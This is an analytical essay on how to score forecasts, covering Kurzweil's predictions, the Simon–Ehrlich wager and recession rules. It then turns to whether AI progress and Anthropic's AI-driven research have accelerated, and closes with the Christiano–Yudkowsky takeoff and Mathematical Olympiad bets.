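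The choice of milestones can produce such a line by itself. Suppose a historian keeps only events that are each half as old as the one before: 8,000 years ago, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000. The wait for the next event is always half the age of the current one, so the points fall exactly on a line, whatever happened in history. A historian who used the same rule in 1900 would have found progress accelerating towards 1900. Real lists don't follow this rule exactly, but people divide the recent past more finely. Radio, television and the personal computer get an entry each, while hundreds of thousands of years of stone tools may get one or two.

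Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists, most of which other people had compiled for other purposes. This largely addresses the suspicion that he picked events to suit his argument, but it does not help if the compilers all gave more detail to recent times.

Modis had a special interest in the matter when he wrote *The Singularity Myth* (2006), because ten years earlier he had thought he was the first to discover this acceleration. Kurzweil's book also uses a set of "canonical milestones" that Modis assembled. Their dates are generally averages of clusters of events, according to Modis, so someone first had to decide which events belong together. Modis accuses Kurzweil of defining terms imprecisely, checking data carelessly and failing to estimate uncertainties.

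Modis's rival theory is that growth comes in S-curves, which start slowly, steepen and level off, with slow periods between one curve and the next. In *There will be no singularity*, Modis (2011) therefore expects no runaway exponential trends before the middle of the century. That forecast has a date, but no one can score it without an indicator and a threshold for "runaway".

Kurzweil also deserves credit for making predictions that are easier to check, with years attached. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%, a figure that others, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, have repeated (Luu, *Futurist predictions*). *Ray Kurzweil's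 Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum) reports another self-assessment, in which he judged 102 of 108 predictions from the same book entirely or essentially correct.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order. A second group worked separately through Youtopia, a website for volunteers.

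| Scorer | Statements counted | Right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, shorter list | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% |

Kurzweil's replies to earlier critics explain some of the gap. He complains that they pick out a few failures and ignore the rest, which is fair to say of some critics but not of a count that covers every statement. He also says that the book made predictions for decades, not single years, so a prediction that was only a few years from coming true in 2009 counts as essentially correct. For example, by his account, translating telephones were not on sale in June 2009 but were popular applications by that December. The decade reading is defensible, but he stated this tolerance in 2010, when he could see which predictions had just missed. Without the 12 "essentially correct"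 predictions, his score would still be 78%.

Most of the difference must come from how one interprets the words and divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counts this as correct because people carried devices in their pockets and wore small iPods as pins, and he considers it unfair to restrict "personal computer" to what shops sold under that name. For his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye, he requires only that some exist. A reader in 1999 would probably have pictured something more widespread, but nothing in the book rules out his reading.

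The score also depends on how the text is divided into statements. One passage says that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel, though local roads are still conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true. Under this method, an author who adds "and much will stay the same" to each bold prediction can hardly score below half.

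The volunteers also came from internet forums, and some may not have known about a rare product that proved Kurzweil right. No one assessed another author's 1999 predictions the same way, so there is no baseline. Armstrong thinks that even 30% is well above chance for claims this specific, and calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, this time with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019*, the grades were 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Several of the worst failures concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images. If Kurzweil predicted the right events but dated them too early, many of the statements now marked false should come true by 2029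 or 2039. The volunteers' grades provide a fixed baseline for checking this.

### Perez and the turning point that keeps going

The economist Carlota Perez belongs to a tradition that sees long waves in economic history. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five technological revolutions since 1771, each of which takes roughly half a century to spread. The latest starts in 1971 with Intel's first microprocessor. Each revolution begins with an *installation* period, when investors pour money into the new technology until a bubble forms and bursts. In a later *deployment* period, the technology spreads through the whole economy and more people benefit, sometimes in a golden age.

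Perez's turning point lies between the two. She defines it as a process, not a bend in a chart, in which governments and businesses change the rules so that production, rather than finance, leads the economy. She allows it to last from months to many years. For the first four revolutions, she dates it to 1793–97, 1848–50, 1893–95 and, for the United States, 1929–43.

Perez's 2002 book dates the start of the information age's turning point to 2001, after the collapse of internet shares, and leaves the end open. After the financial crisis of 2008, Perez argued in "The double bubble at the turn of the century" (2009) that the two crashes were stages of a single event. She argued that the first had not brought the usual reforms, so cheap credit and unregulated finance inflated a second bubble. In the 2010s she still described the turning point as unfinished and called for policies, especially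 green ones, that would begin the golden age.

This explanation is reasonable as history, and it follows from her definition, since a turning point made of political decisions has no timetable. It also makes her theory hard to score. Readers could call the 2002 book wrong or prescient, depending on whether they read it as a forecast of a golden age in that decade or as a warning that crashes continue until the rules change. Her longest earlier turning point lasted 14 years, while the present one has lasted 25 if it began in 2001 and still continues. If she had stated in 2002 how long a turning point can last before the pattern has failed, readers could tell whether this is a delay or a refutation.

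### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon settled the terms of their bet in advance. Ehrlich expected population growth to make resources scarce, and Simon expected human ingenuity to make them cheaper. Simon let Ehrlich choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year. With two colleagues, Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. According to *Was Julian Simon just lucky* (2021), the parties formalised the ten-year bet on 29 September 1980. They would compare the inflation-adjusted price of $1,000 worth of metals, $200 of each, at the start and end of the period.

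The prices of all five metals fell. HumanProgress' *Luck or insight* reports that Ehrlich lost $576.07, which means the metals had lost almost 58% of their real value. Nobody could dispute which indicator and period applied or who had won.

But people later credited Simon with a much larger claim, that technology overcomes scarcity in general. To see how much the result depended on the decade, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, replayed the bet for every ten-year window from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99, and the decade he actually bet on was among the 15 worst for him. He would also have won 50 of the 84 possible 25-year bets.

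This supports the view that Simon was lucky in his decade, but it is weak evidence that Ehrlich was right about scarcity. The 99 windows overlap heavily, and a record of 109 years contains only ten separate decades. An earlier study by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and colleagues cite, found that Simon would have won five of the ten by large margins, as well as a bet over the whole century. Even if Ehrlich had won six of the ten, it would mean little, because a fair coin gives at least six heads in ten tosses about 38% of the time.

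Kiel and colleagues' average also depends on its last window. In a working paper with data up to 2007, they found an average return for Ehrlich of 10.5% per ten-year bet. Adding 2008 raised the average to 12.8%. If the older data stayed the same, the one new window, from 1998 to 2008, must have returned roughly 240%. That window ended near the top of a commodity boom.

Simon and Ehrlich fixed the terms of their bet in advance, which prevented any quarrel over who won. But a bet over one period gives only one result, and business cycles, cartels and speculation also affect metal prices. In *Better lucky than good*, Emmett and Grabowski treat the bet as a short sale, in which Simon in effect sold Ehrlich's metals, hoping they would become cheaper. They can then ask whether the metals, amounts and period were sensible choices given what was known in 1980, which tests skill better than the outcome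 does.

A proposed rematch between Ehrlich and Simon fell through because they could not agree on which indicators to use. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and farmland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. On the indicators that can be measured well, Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead over the ten years they proposed. Each side had picked indicators on which it expected to win, and both sides' forecasts could have been correct.

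### Recession signals as a control

Recession detection is a useful comparison because economists publish their indicators every month and recessions happen often enough to test them. The US index of leading indicators combines series that tend to turn before the economy does, such as new orders and building permits. Its record is impressive when charted using the final data.

In "Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index" (1991), Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested how well the index would have worked for someone using it at the time. For each month, they used only the first-published and partly revised figures that a forecaster could have had on that date. The index predicted industrial output substantially less well with these figures. Late corrections to the data were part of the problem. The index's compilers had also changed its components and weights over the years,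 after seeing which series had led past recessions, so the revised index was partly fitted to the recessions it appears to predict. The result therefore depends on which vintage of the data is used, and a reader can't detect that choice from the final chart.

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a simpler signal in 2019. A recession has probably begun if the three-month average of the US unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest value in the previous twelve months. Sahm chose the half-point threshold with past recessions in view, so the rule's record of identifying every recession since 1970 without a false alarm is a hindcast.

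A real test came in August 2024, when the government published July's unemployment rate. The three-month average had risen to 4.13%, 0.53 points above its low of 3.60%, which triggered the rule, yet output kept growing for the rest of the year. Sahm said at the time that she did not think a recession had started, because part of the rise came from more people looking for work, including recent immigrants, and not from lost jobs.

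She may well have been right about the cause. She had also designed the rule to start emergency payments to households quickly, and an occasional false alarm is tolerable for that purpose. But the alarm was false, and everyone could recognise that because the rule contained a numerical threshold. If the size of the labour force matters, an improved rule can include it before unemployment next rises.

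### Remembering and defending a forecast

None of this requires dishonesty. In "Hindsight ≠ Foresight" (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some groups that one of the outcomes had occurred, naming a different one to each group. People rated the outcome they were told about as more likely than people who were told nothing did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, an effect called *hindsight bias*.

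It also affects how people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to results they believed had happened. The researchers could detect the error only because they had kept the original answers.

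When a record does exist, forecasters can still argue about what it means. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from nearly 300 experts over about two decades and went back to those whose predictions had failed. Few concluded that their worldview was wrong. Some said the conditions for the forecast had never been met, an argument that can also be used to defend the 1960 population equation. Others blamed an unforeseeable shock or said the predicted event had almost happened. Still others said they were wrong only about the timing, as Kurzweil does about things that were a few years away in 2009.

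Any of these defences can be true. A forecast that an event will happen by 2009 probably does contain more insight if the event happens in 2011 than if it never happens. But Tetlock was suspicious because experts used these arguments mainly after failures. Those whose predictions had succeeded rarely volunteered that the event had nearly not happened, or that they would have been wrong over a different decade, though a winner in Simon's position would have had good reason to.

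## Has AI progress sped up, and does the answer depend on the date chosen?

Epoch AI, METR and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have each reported that AI progress has sped up. They identified the speed-up from scores they already had, so its size depends on which years, models and tests they compared.

### Three starting years for one series

The simplest comparison requires only a starting year, not a break date. METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a doubling time summarizes their growth. METR (2026) gave doubling times for three windows with different starting years in its January Time Horizon 1.1 update. A doubling time of D days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/D) a year.

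| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | A one-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 13 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 295 hours |

The values in the last column range from less than two days to more than seven weeks of work, at 40 hours a week. All three rates describe the same series correctly. Because the windows are nested, the 197-day figure includes the fast recent years, so growth before 2024 must have been slower than that figure suggests.

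This evidence of acceleration is uncertain because the measurements changed partway through the series. METR replaced part of its task set for this update and did not re-estimate the models from before 2023, so the longest series joins two sets of measurements. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. The horizons of the strongest models depend most on those long tasks. If the estimates are too long, the series overstates recent horizons and growth since 2024, and if they are too short, it understates both.

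### Epoch AI's date in April 2024

Epoch AI searched for the date at which its index, the ECI, changed slope, rather than comparing starting years. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that set a new record on release. It then fitted a line with one bend at each of 5,000 candidate dates in the middle 80% of the period and chose the date with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

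Epoch compared the bent line with a straight one using two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which combine how closely a model fits the data with a penalty for each constant it uses. The odds favored the bent line by 13.5 to 1 under AIC and 5.7 to 1 under BIC. But both scores count the break date as one ordinary constant, which corrects too little for the search used to find that date.

It is possible to work back from the AIC scores to the test statistic T for a bend. They imply that the straight line's squared errors were about 72% larger in total than the bent line's. With 17 points and three constants besides the date,

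$$T^2 \approx (17-3)\times 0.72 \approx 10, \qquad T \approx 3.2$$

That is well above the threshold of about 2.1 for a date named beforehand, but only just above the 3.108 that Beaulieu and colleagues needed after searching for the date. Their threshold does not apply exactly here. Having only 17 points should raise it, but these scores may be less correlated from one observation to the next than temperatures are, which could lower it. Epoch did not report simulating a threshold for its own data.

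Epoch ran a bootstrap, drawing new datasets at random from the real one and repeating the analysis on each, including the search for the break. Its intervals therefore include uncertainty about the date. In 90% of the redrawn datasets, the break fell between 17 March 2023 and 19 August 2024, and the slope ratio between 1.3 and 3.1. But the redrawn datasets all come from data that already contain the apparent bend, so they indicate how precisely Epoch has located the bend if it is real, not how often a straight trend with noise would produce one.

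Epoch links the acceleration to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first of these in Epoch's data, came out on 12 September 2024, about three weeks after that interval for the break ends. The gap may arise because Epoch fitted two lines that have to meet. If scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, the best-fitting bend would come before the jump, because connected lines can only rise gradually to the higher scores. The estimated date of an acceleration can therefore be months away from the event that caused it.

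Epoch calculates that METR's time horizons also grew faster from October 2024, by 40%. This speed-up is smaller than the one in the ECI and starts six months later. The two results are also less independent than they look, because the same companies were training the same models to do well at code and mathematics, which count heavily in both measures.

### Testing the curves on later data

A better check is whether an accelerating curve predicts scores that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applies this check to four indicators: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index based on several mathematics benchmarks, and another based on WeirdML V2, a coding test.

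Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, including a straight line, a line that could bend once, an exponential, a hyperbola like the doomsday curve, and separate lines for reasoning models and all others. It then tested the curves with an *expanding window*. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024, recorded its errors in predicting all later data, added the next observation, and repeated the process. Epoch measured the errors at five distances, from the next model to twelve months ahead. It says it chose six months as the main one beforehand, which left it less room to pick a flattering combination afterwards. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, for instance by counting only the main numbered releases of three companies, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

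On three of the four indicators, accelerating curves predicted better than the straight line. The pair of separate lines did best, with a jump in level when reasoning models arrived and a line for those models two to three times as steep as the other. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each indicator, so Epoch does not claim to know the exact growth rate.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line fitted its data best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not focused their training on working under such limits. They have focused on tasks whose answers a computer can check, because they can reward correct answers automatically. On this view, the acceleration is real but limited to some kinds of task. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year of models released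 before reasoning models, which is too little to reveal a modest change in slope.

This is the best evidence that something changed in 2024. Each curve was tested on scores it had not been fitted to, but the test is still partly a hindcast because Epoch wrote the list of curves in 2026. A forecaster in June 2024 could have fitted the straight line or the exponential, but not the second line of the winning pair, because there were no reasoning models yet to fit it to.

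### One strong model and three slope ratios

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which METR and others call the AECI, based on a different set of tests. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's earlier models. In the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic compared the rate of improvement before and after a break in the trend. The later rate was 1.86, 2.00 or 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on which model Anthropic chose as the break.

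The reason for such a spread is simple. Suppose scores follow an old line at b points a year, and the newest model lands d points above it. If the second line starts on the old one w years before that model and runs straight to it, the slope ratio is

$$r = 1 + \frac{d}{b\,w}$$

The system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, has the numbers needed to try this. Anthropic fitted a line through eight of its record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that rate.

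| Break placed before Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |

Anthropic fitted its lines to several models at once, so these are not its ratios, but they show why a late break date produces such a high ratio. The same 5.8-point gain nearly quadruples the rate of progress or raises it by two fifths, depending on how many months the gain is spread over. None of the three rows is evidence of how the next model will perform.

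Opus 4.7 supplied some evidence on that. It came out after Mythos Preview and landed about one point above the old line, which Anthropic considered within the error bars. Anthropic also pointed out that Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so did not set a record. That follows from the rule of using only record-setting models, which is a reasonable rule for measuring the frontier. But it means that a new model on the old trend leaves the calculation unchanged, while one far above it can double the result. (Opus is also a separate product line, so its place on the old trend does not prove that Mythos was a fluke.)

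People disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was ahead of schedule. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, noted that it seemed to be on trend on Epoch's index, but on Anthropic's it represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader replied that both charts used Anthropic's scores, and that in one of them the scores had only been converted to Epoch's scale so that OpenAI's and Google's models could be included. If the reader is right, Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's own trend but in line with the industry's.

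The index can also shift. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it computed the new model's score from 11 tests instead of the 25 it had used before. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* (abstatisticalconsulting) reports that all the values on the new chart had changed slightly. Anyone quoting a slope from this series should therefore say which version it came from.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

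METR's staff then examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR says this means the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

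Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval on both sides, which is sensible because the interval reflects only the scatter of scores on one index, while the range also has to allow for the index being a poor guide.

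METR's estimate of a 1.9-times speed-up would have been lower without unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2 (training finished in July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an earlier estimate of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) He concedes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change,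 but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

The internal models probably do weaken the single-jump explanation, but only if the chart dates all models in the same way. By the formula above, a jump the size of Mythos Preview's, spread over the year since October 2025, gives a ratio of about 1.4, which is below METR's interval. However, developers usually release a model some time after training ends. If a chart dates older models by release and the newest by the end of training, the newest points sit too far to the left and the line looks steeper. A three-month mismatch in a twelve-month window would by itself turn a steady trend into a ratio of 1.25. Together with one jump the size of Mythos Preview's, it would produce a ratio of about 1.7, which is well inside the interval.

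The choice of October 2025 also needs a reason. If someone chose it because the points began to climb then, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow, unless METR widened it to account for searching the data for a date. The date also can't simply mark when AI began to drive the research, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the late-2025 acceleration.

Looking beyond the index, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Infobae reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from the use of AI. If so, the remaining 20% would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.2 without AI. Anthropic employees reported a much larger effect in informal polls, where users of the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average.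 METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster worker does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Readers can see METR's conclusion and the benchmark argument for it, but they have to trust METR for the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR had little reason to exaggerate. Its team had not expected a large acceleration, according to thezvi, who also recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

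### The same year on Epoch AI's public index

The industry-wide frontier shows no such doubling. Epoch AI, using data up to 1 September 2026, estimates that the best public ECI score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. The score rose from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch's earlier analysis found a rise of 15.5 points a year from April 2024 to December 2025, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted the later scores well.

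Part of the difference may come from Anthropic's slower earlier growth. In Epoch's data, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.4 in September 2025, a rise of 12.5 points a year, compared with about 15.5 for the frontier as a whole. If Anthropic had kept up with the frontier in those years and then moved at its present speed, its slope ratio would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. This estimate is rough because it mixes two indices and uses only two end points, but it is consistent with METR's caution that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

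The gap could also close if the public trend steepens. The public index will include Anthropic's internal models only if the company releases them, and other companies may also have unreleased models. If these models are released, the public trend would steepen some months after the internal one, so the public trend is a useful check on METR's finding.

### Four explanations and the data that would separate them

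At least four explanations fit the scores since October 2025 so far, but they lead to different predictions for the next year. The figures below use 13.6 points a year as the old pace on Anthropic's index, so 1.9 times that pace is about 26 points a year.

| Explanation | What happened | What later scores should look like |
|---|---|---|
| New slope | Anthropic now improves its models faster, and continues to | About 26 points a year, with the public index steepening as these models come out |
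| One-off step | One advance raised the level of all later models | About 14 points a year again, on a line parallel to the old one but higher |
| Slow baseline | Anthropic was behind in 2023–2025 and has caught up | Anthropic's models stay close to other companies' trend and do not pull away |
| Measurement artefact | The choice of tests or the dating of models exaggerated the change | The ratio falls towards one when old and new models take the same fresh tests and are dated alike |

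The first two accounts differ by about 12 points after a year and 6 after six months. Mythos Preview stood out by about six points, so six months of new models from October 2026 should begin to distinguish the two accounts. If AI's share of the research keeps rising and each model speeds up work on the next, the pace should exceed 26 points a year. METR takes that possibility seriously because it saw no clear bottleneck for the next twelve months, although it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and is not confident.

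The artefact explanation will take longer to judge, because adding more points to the same chart can't settle it. METR says the AECI might overstate the acceleration because it concentrates on tasks with easily verified answers. A test from outside the usual targets can behave differently, as WeirdML already has. But METR also saw signs that the index sometimes understates the growth in practical effects.

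A mixture of the four explanations seems more likely than any one alone. Anthropic has probably sped up since October 2025, because without a lasting speed-up, the step, the slow start and the dating problem would all have to be fairly large to explain the 1.9 figure together. But the lasting change could easily be closer to 1.3 than 2, and the public index does not yet show the rest of the industry speeding up.

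### How soon could anyone detect a doubling?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how quickly such a change would become visible. Their paper describes the method behind the ECI. It places models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model's score depends on its capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α that says how widely the difficulty of the tasks varies:

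$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores in which capability rose steadily until a certain date and then twice as fast, while benchmarks became harder at a steady rate. Their method estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, after noise was added. It then fitted a line with one bend through the frontier models and flagged an acceleration if the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a set threshold.

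With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. This assumes that all models speed up at the same moment and that one number can describe what a model can do. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did, so a speed-up at one company should take longer to find. Noise mattered much more, since raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

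In simulations with no acceleration, the false alarm rate averaged 38%, and ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6. The method's speed and its false alarms probably have the same source. The method uses only the ratio of the slopes and not the ratio's standard error, and a slope fitted to a few months of data can be steep by chance. Ho and colleagues call the approach ad hoc and recommend it for flagging changes that deserve a closer look.

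On real scores, the method placed a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2, so the best-known acceleration in AI did not quite count as one. It would have counted with a threshold of 1.9. Straight trends often gave ratios above 2 in the simulations, so a ratio of 1.95 is weak evidence on its own, and the case for a change in 2024 depends more on Epoch's later test of predictions.

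Ho and colleagues also found that extending the trend in September 2024 would have produced a forecast slightly too low for the following year. They disclosed that they chose this date because reasoning models were just arriving, which made it close to the worst possible time to extend a straight line.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The argument over slopes matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safety measures to its models' abilities, contains a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the new assessment with the policy and concluded that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed," as quoted by thezvi. METR's own *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes a more limited claim about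 earlier models. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and to an argument that overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR says in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration under way.

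Anthropic does not dispute that its research has sped up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for applying the policy, wrote on 5 November that he shared many of METR's conclusions, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI contributes. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands in relation to the policy.

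That analysis will need a baseline for the earlier pace. If the threshold is a doubling of that pace, Anthropic is close to it when measured against its own record before October 2025 but well short of it when measured against the industry's. Anthropic, Cotra and METR could accept the same scores and still give different answers. Anthropic now has to choose its baseline after seeing what result each one gives.

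## Which indicators and thresholds are worth fixing?

If Anthropic had chosen its baseline before the scores came in, there would be less to argue about now. But a forecaster can fix an indicator, a threshold and a date years ahead and still learn nothing from the result if everyone expected it.

### What a yes or a no is worth

Suppose Ann gives an 80% probability that a benchmark score will pass some threshold by the end of next year, and Bob gives 30%. An onlooker who is unsure which of them understands AI better can use Bayes' rule:

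$$\text{new odds on Ann} = \text{old odds on Ann} \times \frac{\text{Ann's probability for what happened}}{\text{Bob's probability for what happened}}$$

If the score passes, the odds shift towards Ann by a factor of 80/30, or about 2.7. If it doesn't, they shift towards Bob by a factor of 70/20, or 3.5. If Ann and Bob had both said 95%, neither result would move the odds at all. (A miss would surprise them both, but it wouldn't tell the onlooker whom to trust.)

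Statisticians often measure such shifts in *bits*, where one bit doubles the odds. The last column below gives the average gain per question if Ann's probability is correct.

| Ann | Bob | A yes favours Ann by | A no favours Bob by | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 0.77 bits |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 10 | 0.10 bits |
| 16% | 8% | 2 | 1.1 | 0.05 bits |
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

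A threshold is therefore worth fixing when people with rival views give it clearly different probabilities, and when neither outcome is a remote possibility.

### Slow and fast takeoff

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, tried hard to find such a question. (This Christiano is not the economist who tested US output for breaks.) They disagree about *takeoff*, the transition from AI with a little influence to AI with overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries and fast if it takes minutes to days. But AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people rarely specify what would count as a takeoff. In 2018, Christiano proposed a test that counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

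A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows where the line between slow and fast falls. Suppose AI can do any work that people do, so total output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the total first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. AI output was close to zero four years before that year began, so the total had already almost doubled, and a little growth in human output would make it a full doubling. This takeoff therefore barely counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 1.5 to 3. The total had grown by only half in the four years before, so this takeoff counts as fast.

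Christiano put about 30% on a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky thought a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends was much more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own. They disagreed enough for the test to be informative, but its result would come too late to help anyone. In the tripling example, the four-year doubling is complete only when AI already produces as much as all of humanity.

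Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the essay behind this test in September 2021, and by November they were discussing forecasts that would resolve sooner. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a bet on economic growth. He put a 25% chance on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win the bet by then unless the world was ending.

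### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put 8% on an AI built before the contest winning gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as 16%. These numbers are in the table's third row. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did.

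Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and he wrote a rule for identifying that problem. He would count problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). In either case, he would count problem 3. He would have liked to choose after seeing the problems, but he thought it better to commit to a procedure.

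Christiano's rule mattered in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems reached a silver-medal score and solved problem 6, which only five contestants had fully solved. Problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selected problem 3, which the systems did not solve. Without the rule, Christiano and his critics could each have picked the problem that suited them.

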